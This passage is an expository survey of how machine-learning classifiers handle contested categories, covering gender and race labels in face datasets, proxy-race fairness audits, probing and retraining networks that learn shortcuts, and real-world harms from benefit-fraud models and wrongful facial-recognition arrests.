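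Keyes also describes a study that checked one program against Twitter profiles. The researchers counted users who called themselves "wife" or "mom" as female and those who called themselves "husband" or "dad" as male, and the program agreed for 82 and 86 percent of them, respectively. Because the researchers sorted everyone into the same two categories, they could not identify people whom those categories did not fit.

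Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, collected 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people used to describe their gender. Four commercial services classified the photographs. The table shows how often their answers matched the hashtag.

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
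| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

The other three hashtags were #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary. Scheuerman and colleagues set the services' accuracy for these at zero without measuring it, because the services could answer only "male" or "female". Such a service will misclassify anyone who is neither, however many photographs it is trained on.

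The errors for transgender men and women, whose gender differs from the one assigned to them at birth, are a separate problem, because the classifiers did have the correct label available. Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the companies' training data included few or no transgender people, although they could not see the data. If so, more examples might help, but only to the extent that gender can be determined from a face. Suppose a classifier cannot distinguish the faces of 90 women from those of 10 transgender men. It would be most accurate if it labeled all 100 people "female", but it would then misclassify all 10 transgender men.

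The target concept in this study was self-stated gender, but a photograph shows only how people look. Microsoft's image-labelling service, for example, described a transgender man with long wavy hair, eyeliner and red lipstick as a "woman". The hashtags are also an imperfect record of what people would say about themselves, because some people use several and some who use #man are transgender.

### Racial labels in face datasets

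Researchers often test face-analysis programs for racial bias on datasets whose annotators assigned each person a race, largely by looking at the face. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, examined four such datasets whose faces can be sorted into the same four categories: Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. They trained the same kind of network on each dataset, treated each network as an approximation of the rules that dataset's annotators used, and compared the networks' answers for the same faces.

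| Dataset used for training | People in dataset | Accuracy on new faces from that dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 800 | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 11,400 | 93.0% | 80.8% |

Accuracy here means agreement with a dataset's annotators, since there is no independent standard. On datasets they weren't trained on, all four networks did far better than guessing, which would be right about 25 percent of the time, so the datasets' racial categories have much in common. But every network did worse on those datasets than on its own.

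Khan and Fu also measured how much the four networks agreed, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The average score was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for East Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White. In the two datasets with several photographs of each person, the networks disagreed repeatedly about the same people, which random mistakes would not explain.

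To find out whom the categories fit, Khan and Fu collected 298 photographs of people from eight ethnic groups and measured agreement for each group:

| Ethnic group | Photographs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

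"One Label, One Billion Faces" concludes that face datasets with race labels encode stereotypes. According to the paper, networks trained on different datasets label Black faces consistently partly because the datasets contain a narrow range of them. Most members of the African diaspora in the United States have West or Central African ancestry, so datasets built from American photographs may include few faces like those of Ethiopians.

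That account leaves open whether the problem lies in the category or the sample. To test this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a network on each third. For three of the four datasets, networks trained on thirds of the same dataset agreed with one another more than networks trained on different whole datasets did, despite having less data. Khan and Fu take this as evidence that the annotators' rules conflict. But thirds of one dataset also share sources of photographs, so the experiment does not fully rule out differences between the samples. There are also few photographs of the ethnic groups, and the researchers chose them by hand.

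Whichever explanation is right, the taxonomy has no category for Indigenous Americans and no obvious place for people from the Middle East or North Africa, and people of mixed ancestry may belong in two categories at once. A dataset with equal numbers of people from all four categories may still contain no Ethiopians. A program that passes a bias test on one dataset may also fail on another that uses the same category names.

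### Whether to keep contested categories

Some scholars treat classification systems as products of the institutions that make them. Scheuerman and colleagues draw on Bowker and Star (1999), who examined the cultural, political and historical decisions behind such systems. Bowker and Star call things that fit none of a system's categories "residual", and they use "torque" for the strain on people whose lives do not match the categories assigned to them. Crawford and Paglen argue that every layer of a training set is political, from the taxonomy to the individual labelled image.

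ImageNet's animals are a difficult case for the broadest version of this view. Black-footed ferrets and pet ferrets are different species whatever annotators call them, so a specialist can overrule a label. But people decided which animals to list. ImageNet has 93 categories of wild mammals and 27 of insects, although scientists know of about 6,000 mammal species and a million insect species. Its "tusker" category, for elephants with long tusks, is not a species and overlaps with "African elephant".

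Who should label a person's race or gender depends on what the label is meant to measure. Designers who want to know how people identify have to ask them, but what strangers see may be more relevant to how strangers treat people. Khan and Fu cite Hanna and colleagues, who argue that researchers cannot ignore racial categories because people are affected by the race that others believe them to be. When the label is meant to capture how others see a person, an annotator's guess may have reasonable construct validity even if the person in the photograph would choose another label.

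Benthall and Haynes recommend replacing racial categories because using them to measure fairness may entrench them. Khan and Fu also want something more flexible, but they accept that measuring fairness in practice requires some reference to real social groups. *Gender Shades*, for example, had to sort faces by skin type and as male or female to reveal the high error rates for darker-skinned women. Keyes criticises this two-way division of gender.

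### Audits that guess people's race

Many institutions have no racial labels. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but generally bars them from recording an applicant's race, except for mortgages. Regulators have therefore estimated race from names and addresses, most prominently in 2013, when they ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million over car loans. Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers include the same approach.

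The usual method combines two sources of census data. If s is a person's surname, g is where the person lives and r is a racial group, then

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in place g. The sum covers all groups r′, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 60 percent of people with some surname are white and 40 percent are Black. If one of them lives in an area with 0.4 percent of the state's Black residents and 0.1 percent of its white residents, the method gives that person a 73 percent chance of being Black. If the same person moves to an area with 0.05 percent of the Black residents and 0.3 percent of the white residents, the chance falls to 10 percent. An audit that assigns everyone to the most likely group would record this person as Black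 before the move and white after it.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version of the method that also uses first names. Their data covered 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They matched each voter with the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group, gender and ZIP code. The method labelled about 65 percent of Black voters as Black and 32 percent as white. Of the people it labelled Black, 74 percent were Black and 22 percent were white.

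These errors mix the groups. The average for the people labelled as group j becomes

Σ nₖⱼ × βₖ / ñⱼ

where nₖⱼ is the number of people from group k whom the method puts in group j, βₖ is the true average for group k, and ñⱼ is the total number labelled j. By the voters' own reports, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. If the errors only mixed the groups, people labelled Black would pay $2.08 more than the true white average, and people labelled white would pay $0.37 more, largely because 140,000 of them are Black. The audit would then find a gap of $1.71, about a third too small.

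The premium gap between people labelled Black and those labelled white was $3.42, larger than the true gap. The method tends to assign people the most common race in their area, and premiums were higher in areas with many Black residents. It therefore labels some Black voters in mostly white areas with lower premiums as white, and the people it labels Black come disproportionately from areas with higher premiums. After Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated gap was still too large, at $2.27 instead of $1.74. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the unadjusted estimates were slightly too small.

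The method probably exaggerates the gap in the insurance data, because every premium is a ZIP code average and the method uses the same ZIP code to guess race. If an outcome depends less on where people live, mixing may matter more, and an audit may miss much of a real gap. An auditor who has only names and addresses cannot tell from the method's overall accuracy which error is larger.

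## What the model holds inside

A network that sorts birds by their background may still represent the birds accurately. Suppose its last inner layer has two units. Unit B is +1 when the background is water and −1 when it is land. Unit F is +1 when the bird has the features of a waterbird, such as webbed feet, and −1 when it does not. The output layer computes

2B + F

and answers "waterbird" if the result is positive. A duck on grass scores −2 + 1 = −1, so the network calls it a landbird.

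Such a network represents the concept of a waterbird and uses it, but its output rule does not match the concept. The concept is present in the representation, since F alone is enough to identify every waterbird. The network also uses the concept, since changing F from −1 to +1 raises the score by 2. But that change never alters the answer, and the learned category is birds on water. If the output layer computed B + 2F instead, the same representation would produce the right category.

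A wrong category does not by itself show that the model's internal features are faulty. Whether they are matters in practice, because replacing an output layer can take minutes, while learning new features means retraining the network.

### Linear probes

The usual way to look for a concept inside a network is to train a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as its input:

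1. Choose a layer and a concept, such as "horse", and collect pictures with and without horses.
2. Run the pictures through the network without changing its weights, and record the layer's activity for each picture as a list of numbers, z.
3. Find weights v and a constant b that make v · z + b positive for pictures with a horse and negative for the others.
4. Test the probe on new pictures.

Researchers can repeat this at every layer to see where information appears. In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) did so for programs that locate objects in images and found that the later layers switched abruptly from generic features to task-specific ones.

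A probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a concept from a weighted sum of a layer's activity. Good performance shows that some weighted sum predicts the concept, but it does not prove that the layer encodes the concept itself, because a probe can learn a shortcut like any other classifier. If the probe does badly, the layer may lack the concept or may encode it in a way that no weighted sum can extract.

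In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on the image network ResNet-50 to detect 148 kinds of object, using 50 pictures with each object and 50 without. For each object, they then trained a second probe without any pictures of that object. For horses, they collected 50 pictures without a horse that the first probe had mistaken for horse pictures, and trained the second probe to separate these from other pictures without horses. When tested on real pictures of the objects, the first probes were right 81 percent of the time on average and the second probes 74 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

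The two probes also had similar weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the sink and toilet probes. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. Images generated to activate the car probe showed roads and vegetation. The building probe often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps to detect sky.

Scenery accounts for only part of the 74 percent. The first probe was trained on pictures of horses, and the pictures it misclassified may have included cows or donkeys, which share real features with horses. In a test that isolates the background better, the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones, and the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83 to 55 percent. The accuracy of probes trained with outlines of the objects fell only from 63 to 59 percent, so the artificial look of the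 new pictures probably does not explain the whole drop.

This failure is not surprising with only 100 training pictures. The layer has far more units than that, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a probe could separate the training pictures perfectly for all 148 objects. Many sets of weights must therefore fit the pictures equally well, including some that respond to the pasture instead of the horse. More examples improved the ordinary probes.

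### Concept vectors

The weights v of a probe point in a direction in the space of possible activity, and researchers call this direction a concept vector. It allows a test of whether the network uses a concept. For a picture with activity z, the test asks how the network's score for some class k would change if the activity moved slightly along v:

S = ∇fₖ(z) · v

Here fₖ is the part of the network that turns the layer's activity into a score for class k, and ∇fₖ is its gradient, the rate at which that score changes with each unit's activity. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of pictures for which S is positive. If the concept has nothing to do with the class, the TCAV score should be about 50 percent.

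Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated it for a dog vector and all 1,000 of ResNet-50's classes. Moving towards "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds about 70 percent of the time, and those of most other classes about 50 percent of the time. So the network uses something that this direction captures. But if the direction mixes dogs with lawns, these percentages cannot show which of the two mattered. Several late layers showed no clear effect for dog breeds, although concepts usually become easier for a probe to detect in later layers.

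Some designers try to avoid the problem by building named concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have labelled, such as the narrowing of a joint in a knee X-ray, and then derives its answer from them. However, a named unit may not track its concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes studies in which such units also responded to the background, and still gave a confident value after researchers masked the part of the picture that showed the concept.

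### Retraining only the last layer

If a network represents the right concept but gives it too little weight, changing the weights should be enough to correct its answers. This idea was surprising in 2022, because many researchers blamed shortcuts on poor representations. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way, then replaced only the last layer. They fitted the new layer on a small set of examples in which the shortcut did not predict the label. In the bird pictures, each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and on water.

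| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Another of their experiments supports the same explanation. They trained a network on bird pictures in which the background always matched the bird. On pictures with mixed backgrounds, its accuracy in the worst group was 38.4 percent. When they put the same birds on plain grey, without retraining the network, that accuracy rose to 94 percent. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start reached 95.5 percent.

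These networks had first trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so the features may have come from there rather than from the flawed pictures. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained a smaller network on Waterbirds from scratch. Retraining its last layer raised accuracy on birds with the unusual background from 67.4 to 73.3 percent. This gain of about 6 points is much smaller than the 18-point gain in the earlier study, though the comparison is rough because the networks differed in size and the ordinary network in the later study had also trained on the balanced pictures.

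Kirichenko and colleagues tested some networks without earlier training, using images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. The label depended on the bottom half, but the top digit always matched the label in the training set. The networks learned to use only the top digit and got every mismatched image wrong. With a new last layer, they could still recognise the bottom half accurately when it showed other digits or clothes, but they did less well with photographs of cars and trucks, unless the training set included a few mismatched images. A shortcut can therefore keep a network from learning a concept properly, at least when the shortcut is much simpler than the concept and always matches the label in training.

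The same was partly true of texture. When shape and texture conflicted, the original ResNet-50 classified images by shape in 21 percent of cases. Fitting only a new last layer to pictures with their normal textures removed raised this to 34 percent, but training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81 percent.

### Why the new last layer helps

Later researchers reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the new examples were as unbalanced as the old ones. If so, the method would have worked without anyone knowing what the shortcut was. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, concluded that the benefit came mostly from better-balanced examples. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the retraining. The new layer clearly improved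 accuracy in the worst group only when its examples were better balanced than the original ones. Methods that seemed to work without such balance had introduced it indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the network got wrong.

Their experiment also provides evidence on whether unbalanced data damages the features. A network with only its last layer retrained was about as accurate in its worst group as one with every layer trained on data with the same balance. The two were especially close on toxic comments. If unbalanced data had badly damaged the features, the network with every layer trained on better data should have been clearly more accurate. These networks had also been trained on other data first.

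### Units that respond to both

Retraining the last layer can discard a unit that responds only to the shortcut, but one that also responds to the concept is harder to deal with. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for such units in a network that classified skin lesions. In its training pictures, 46 percent of harmless lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the cancers did.

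| Lesion | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Harmless, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Cancer, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Cancer, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |

The new layer gave a weight of zero to 96 percent of the units. Some of the remaining units responded to the lesion whether or not there was a patch, while others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. The researchers acknowledge that the maps they used to see what a unit responds to can be inaccurate.

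The retrained classifier recognised 98.6 percent of cancers with a patch but only 85.8 percent of those without. If it ignored patches, it should have done about equally well on both. No real cancers with patches existed, so Le and colleagues had pasted patches onto pictures of cancers for both retraining and testing. The new layer may have learned to recognise a pasted patch as a sign of cancer. Balancing a dataset with pasted patches can therefore replace one shortcut with another.

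Chew and Wang measured how much of a network's output depends on each part of a picture. Their pictures consisted of a photograph, which determined the label, and a handwritten digit, which usually matched it. They replaced the photograph with another one and added up the changes in the outputs, giving E(photo). They then did the same for the digit, giving E(digit). The share of the effect that comes from the photograph is

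E(photo) / (E(photo) + E(digit))

averaged over many pictures. It was 95.6 percent for a network trained with digits that did not predict the label, and 69.9 percent for one trained with the shortcut. Retraining the last layer raised it to 81.6 percent, which closes a little under half of the gap.

Chew and Wang traced much of the remaining reliance on the digit to the step before the last layer, where the network takes the strength of each feature at each position and averages it over all positions. Before the averaging, most positions depended almost entirely on either the photograph or the digit. Afterwards, most units depended on both. Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with a weighted one, whose weights the network computes from the picture, and retrained only this step and the last layer. This raised the photograph's share to 95.2 percent.

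A linear layer can sometimes separate the signals in mixed units. If one unit holds F + B and another F − B, their sum is 2F, and the background cancels out. The layer needs enough different mixtures and enough examples to find the right combination, and it cannot undo a mixture that is not a simple sum. Chew and Wang's remedy offered no advantage when the shortcut was the colour of a digit and so occupied the same positions as its shape. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) instead lets the new classifier draw on features from every layer. On skin images, nearly all the features it selected came from the deeper layers.

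### Sparse autoencoders and edited features

A probe can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a layer's activity into features without being told what they are:

1. Record the layer's activity x for a large number of inputs.
2. Train an encoder that turns x into a list of feature values z, usually much longer than x, and a decoder that turns z back into an approximation x̂.
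3. Minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a penalty that grows with the number of active features), so that only a few features are active for any one input. The number λ sets how much this matters.
4. Look at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly, and give the feature a name.

A small difference between x and x̂ shows that the features capture most of the layer's activity, but not that their names are right or that the network's answers depend on them. To test whether an answer depends on a feature, researchers switch the feature off, or fix it at its average value, and see whether the answer changes.

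Researchers can edit a model by removing some of its internal features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) removed features that a person judged irrelevant to profession from a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, searched for shortcuts in vision transformers, a newer type of image network. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a tool related to the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the results of later layers from the features of earlier ones. Its weights therefore show how strongly one feature feeds into another. They looked for features that were strongly linked to a class but seldom appeared in pictures of it, and found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Earlier work had found the same two shortcuts by other methods.

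Two good examples do not show how often the method is right, and its rule can reject genuine features or accept false ones. A hummingbird's tongue is excellent evidence of a hummingbird, but the rule would reject it because it seldom shows in photographs. The rule would also count grass as a genuine feature of cows, because grass appears behind most of them.

The same researchers then edited a classifier trained on Waterbirds. They kept the features that mattered both for pictures with water and for pictures with land, and fixed the rest at their average values.

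| Features fixed at their average | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% |
| Chosen with a sparse autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| Chosen with the transcoder | 95% | 71% |

The result for random features shows that the choice of features matters. But Chen and colleagues report results for only these two groups, both of birds on land. An edit that just made the classifier label more images "waterbird" would also greatly improve accuracy on waterbirds on land and only slightly reduce it on landbirds on land. It would mainly reduce accuracy on landbirds on water. Without a figure for that group, the table does not establish that the classifier now relies on the bird.

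### Wrong labels and the hidden layers

These experiments all concern shortcuts in data whose labels are mostly correct. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) studied how random label errors affect a network's internal representations. They replaced a share of the training labels with random ones, trained networks of many sizes, and compared the representations with those of networks trained on the original labels.

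Two networks can encode the same information in different units, so comparing them unit by unit would be meaningless. The researchers compared neighbours instead. For each image, they found the image with the most similar representation in network A, and looked up its rank among the image's neighbours in network B, counting the nearest as 0. Their measure, the information imbalance, is

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × (average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A)

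where N is the number of images. They used 2,000. If the representations were unrelated, the average rank would be about 1,000 and Δ would be about 1. If the nearest neighbour in A had an average rank of 10 in B, Δ would be 0.01.

The measure is asymmetric. Suppose A encodes colour and shape but B encodes only colour. Images that are close in A are also close in B, but images that are close in B may have quite different shapes and so be far apart in A. Δ(A → B) is therefore smaller than Δ(B → A), which shows that A holds more information.

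For MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, Umar and colleagues used 4,000 training images and networks with a single hidden layer. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, they used all 50,000 training images and convolutional networks with four stages. The effect of the wrong labels depended on the size of the network:

- In small networks, which could not memorise the training set, the representations learned from partly wrong labels were slightly more informative than those learned from the original ones. On the digits, these networks also made fewer errors.
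- In networks just large enough to memorise the labels, the original labels gave the more informative representations.
- In very large networks, Δ fell towards zero in both directions, so the hidden layers encoded almost the same information with and without the wrong labels.

Yet the very large networks trained on wrong labels still made more errors on new images. The researchers traced the problem to the last step, where the network turns its final hidden layer into one score for each category. An image's neighbours in the hidden layer were largely its neighbours by score too when the network was trained on the original labels, but often not when it was trained on wrong ones. This mismatch grew with the share of wrong labels and appeared only at the last step, even in the networks with four stages. Two large networks trained on the same wrong labels from different starting points had nearly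 equivalent hidden layers but gave noticeably different scores.

Wrong labels may leave a very wide layer intact because labels of any kind hardly shape it, so this result is not strong evidence that wrong labels distort only how a network uses its features. Umar and colleagues also compared the digit networks with networks whose hidden weights were random and never trained. As the networks grew, the representations learned from correct labels became equivalent to these random ones. A very wide layer contains so many arbitrary features that some combination of them will solve an easy task. Wrong labels could do more damage in networks that have to learn difficult features from their labels.

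This robustness did not hold when every label was random. The hidden layers of the digit networks became less informative than untrained ones, and classifiers built on the trained layers were less accurate.

### The shape of the representation

A different measure does show an effect in the last hidden layer. In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) treated each image's representation as a point in space and joined every two points closer than some distance. As this distance grows, loops form among the joined points and later fill in. The total persistence is the sum, over all loops, of the range of distances for which each loop lasts. It is a rough measure of how intricate the cloud of points is.

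The researchers trained the smaller network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after selecting a quarter or half of the training images for random relabelling, then compared correctly and wrongly labelled images within the same network. After 10 passes through the training set, they detected no difference. After 50, the wrongly labelled images had 1.29 times the persistence of the correctly labelled ones when a quarter had been selected, and 1.37 times when half had. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for the overall size of the cloud.

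At that point the network gave only 7 to 11 percent of the mislabelled images their wrong label and still put 71 to 79 percent in their true category. So the last hidden layer already treated these images differently while most of the network's answers were still correct.

The nature of the difference is less clear. When Sun and colleagues compared each set of images with artificial point clouds that had the same spread but no other structure, the contrast between the two sets disappeared. The difference may be only that the mislabelled images are more scattered. The pattern also varied between datasets, and the average strength of the network's activity was a slightly better guide to the amount of error than persistence.

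The two studies can both be right. Umar and colleagues tested whether two networks arrange new images alike, while Sun and colleagues tested whether one network sets mislabelled training images apart from the rest. A network could treat the mislabelled images it has seen differently and still represent new images much as it would have done otherwise. For the people a system will judge, its representation of new cases is what matters.

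### Distorted features or distorted use

For shortcuts, the evidence suggests that flawed data mostly distorts how a network uses its features. This evidence is strongest for networks trained first on a large, varied collection and then on a smaller flawed one. Many classifiers are now built this way, and most of their features come from data without that particular flaw. The evidence is weaker for networks that learn everything from the flawed data, and weakest when the shortcut never fails in training. Random label errors cause little change in the hidden layers of very large networks, but the tests used simple networks and easy images.

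Systematic errors are a harder case because they can teach a network a consistent but wrong distinction. Sun and colleagues tested errors close to this kind. On a version of CIFAR-10 labeled by human annotators, whose mistakes follow patterns, persistence adjusted for scale rose with the share of wrong labels. They also swapped labels between pairs of categories. Unadjusted persistence was 1.4 times as high when the paired categories were dissimilar as when they were similar, so the effect depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Neither experiment involved labels that are wrong more often for one group of people, such as the toxicity labels for tweets in African American English.

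Umar, Sun, Kirichenko and their colleagues did not test proxy labels either. A network trained to predict medical costs would probably learn features of illness, since illness raises costs. It would be less likely to learn signs of an illness that often goes untreated, because those signs would do little to improve its predictions. If so, a new last layer could only partly predict need for care from the network's features, and it would do worst for patients whose costs understated their need. Researchers could test this with the method used for shortcuts. They would train one network on cost and another on a direct measure of health, give both a new last layer fitted to the same health data, and compare their errors for each group of patients.

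## What follows for people who are put in a category

A person whom a classifier puts in the wrong category may lose a loan, a benefit, a place on a care programme or some days of freedom. Error rates count the people harmed this way but do not measure how serious the harm is, so a false positive rate counts a needless phone call the same as a night in a cell.

A category can also harm people by describing them falsely or demeaning them, whether or not anybody acts on it. The pregnant woman whom ImageNet's annotators labelled a "snob" lost nothing material, and a claimant whom officials wrongly suspect of fraud may keep every payment. Reversing a decision does not undo this harm. Accurate labels can also do harm, since a program that correctly guesses that someone is gay can expose that person to contempt or violence.

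Many people never learn that anyone has classified them, or cannot find out why, and so cannot object. Sometimes the bodies that should protect them do not know either. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it heard about the bias in the police's face searches only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office had known for about 20 months.

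### How people change in response to a category

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that categories of people differ from categories of things because people can react to being categorized. Plutonium behaves the same way whatever physicists call it. In *Making Up People* (1986) and later essays, Hacking described a loop in which experts define a kind of person and institutions treat people accordingly. Those people accept, resist or adapt to the description. The experts then find that it no longer fits, and revise it. One of his main examples was multiple personality, which psychiatrists rarely diagnosed before the 1970s. As the diagnosis spread, patients reported more and more personalities, and psychiatrists changed what they expected to see.

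A loop like this can make a mistaken category look correct. In the version of the benefit example with 60 wrong labels, only 120 of the 300 applicants with fluctuating incomes made serious errors, but the office flagged all 300. Suppose the checks are so unpleasant that 80 of the 180 people whose forms were sound do not apply again. If everyone else behaves as before, 120 of the remaining 220 applications, or 55 percent, contain serious errors. A new rule trained on perfect labels would now flag the whole set.

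The philosopher Rachel Cooper objected in *Why Hacking Is Wrong About Human Kinds* (2004) that things other than people also change when someone classifies them. Doctors who identify a bacterium as dangerous treat it with antibiotics, and resistant strains evolve. If she is right, this feedback does not distinguish human categories from others as sharply as Hacking thought.

A more practical objection for classifiers is that people cannot react to a category they have never heard of. Hacking's account partly answers this, because it includes the institutions that act on a category as well as the people in it. The applicants in the example who stay away need only know about the checks, not the rule. But they might also have stayed away if the office had chosen whom to check at random, and only a comparison with random checks could show how much the category itself contributed.

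### Groups that discrimination law does not recognise

Discrimination law mostly protects people on listed grounds, such as race, sex, religion and age. A model can sort people by which browser they use, how fast they scroll or whether they own a dog, and by unnamed combinations of such features. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) that the law should protect these groups too. Lawyers often justify protecting race or sex by pointing out that people cannot change them. Wachter argues that people have just as little control over a group that they do not know exists, that they did not choose to join, and whose boundaries may move whenever the developer retrains the model.

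One objection is that traits were never protected only because people cannot change them. Race and sex are protected largely because people have used them for centuries to deny others work, housing and respect, and people who scroll slowly have no such history. The argument may also apply too broadly. Almost every credit score depends on facts that borrowers cannot easily control, so a law against disadvantaging any such group would threaten most statistical decisions. People in these groups may benefit more from a right to have decisions about them based on sound reasons than from a right against discrimination.

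The objection is strongest when a group exists in only one company's model, since its members can go elsewhere. It is weaker when many institutions use the same model, because all of them can then refuse people who share nothing except how the model scores them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits, mostly during the 2010s, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Officials often reclaimed the whole benefit for a small fault. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove she had paid her €500 share of the costs might have to return all of it. Officials also put many parents in a category called "intent or gross negligence", which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

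From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a model to choose applications for manual checks. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who checked high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled that this use of nationality was discriminatory, and fined the administration.

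Using nationality was therefore an error in the choice of features. It is less clear how far wrong labels also shaped the model. Earlier officials may have been quicker to record faults against migrants, or people who read little Dutch may really have made more mistakes on the forms.

The model was also only one of the ways families came under investigation. Many were investigated because officials suspected the agency that arranged their childcare and treated all its clients as suspects. The rules on repayment determined how much families suffered, and even a perfectly accurate model would have sent parents with trivial faults to officials who demanded everything back.

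### Danish benefit claimants

Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, uses models to look for fraud. Amnesty International studied them between 2022 and 2024 and describes its work in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How We Did It*. A model called Really Single is meant to predict whether people who claim extra payments for single parents or pensioners really live alone. Its inputs include "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns, terms the law does not define. A three-generation household, which is common among migrants, may count as atypical. Another model, Model Abroad, scores claimants' ties to countries outside the European Economic Area.

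Amnesty carried out 34 interviews and two group discussions, some of them with disabled people and with women who had come to Denmark as refugees. One person compared living with the threat of a fraud investigation to "sitting at the end of the gun". Others described depression caused by constant questioning. Amnesty found many of the claimants through organisations that represent disabled people and minorities, and had difficulty finding people who would talk because many feared reprisals. The interviews are good evidence of what an investigation can do to someone, but not of how many people feel this way. Some of the distress would probably remain even if caseworkers chose whom to investigate without a model.

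Much less is known about the models' errors. The agency gave Amnesty redacted design documents but refused access to the code and data, saying that the data were sensitive and that fraudsters could exploit the details. It also said it held no demographic data on the people its models had scored and overwrites the record of which cases were high-risk. Without those records, nobody can calculate whether the models wrongly flag migrants more often than other people. The risk of fraud is a reason to keep some inputs secret, but a poor reason for having no totals by group, since those would help nobody to cheat. Danish authorities dispute parts of Amnesty's findings.

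### Arrests after a face match

In 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested Richard Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. Facial recognition software had matched an image of the suspect to Dillon's photograph, but he told police he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, Dillon was later cleared, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union against the police department and others. The complaint alleges that the police let the software "stand in for an investigation". CBS News reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years.

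New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a facial recognition search. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and says the man police wanted was 5 feet 6. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest people based on a facial recognition search alone.

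These cases show that officers had evidence against the match, such as an alibi or a suspect's height, and made the arrest anyway. They do not establish that scarce training data caused the false matches, because a blurred image or a large database that happens to contain a lookalike can also produce one.

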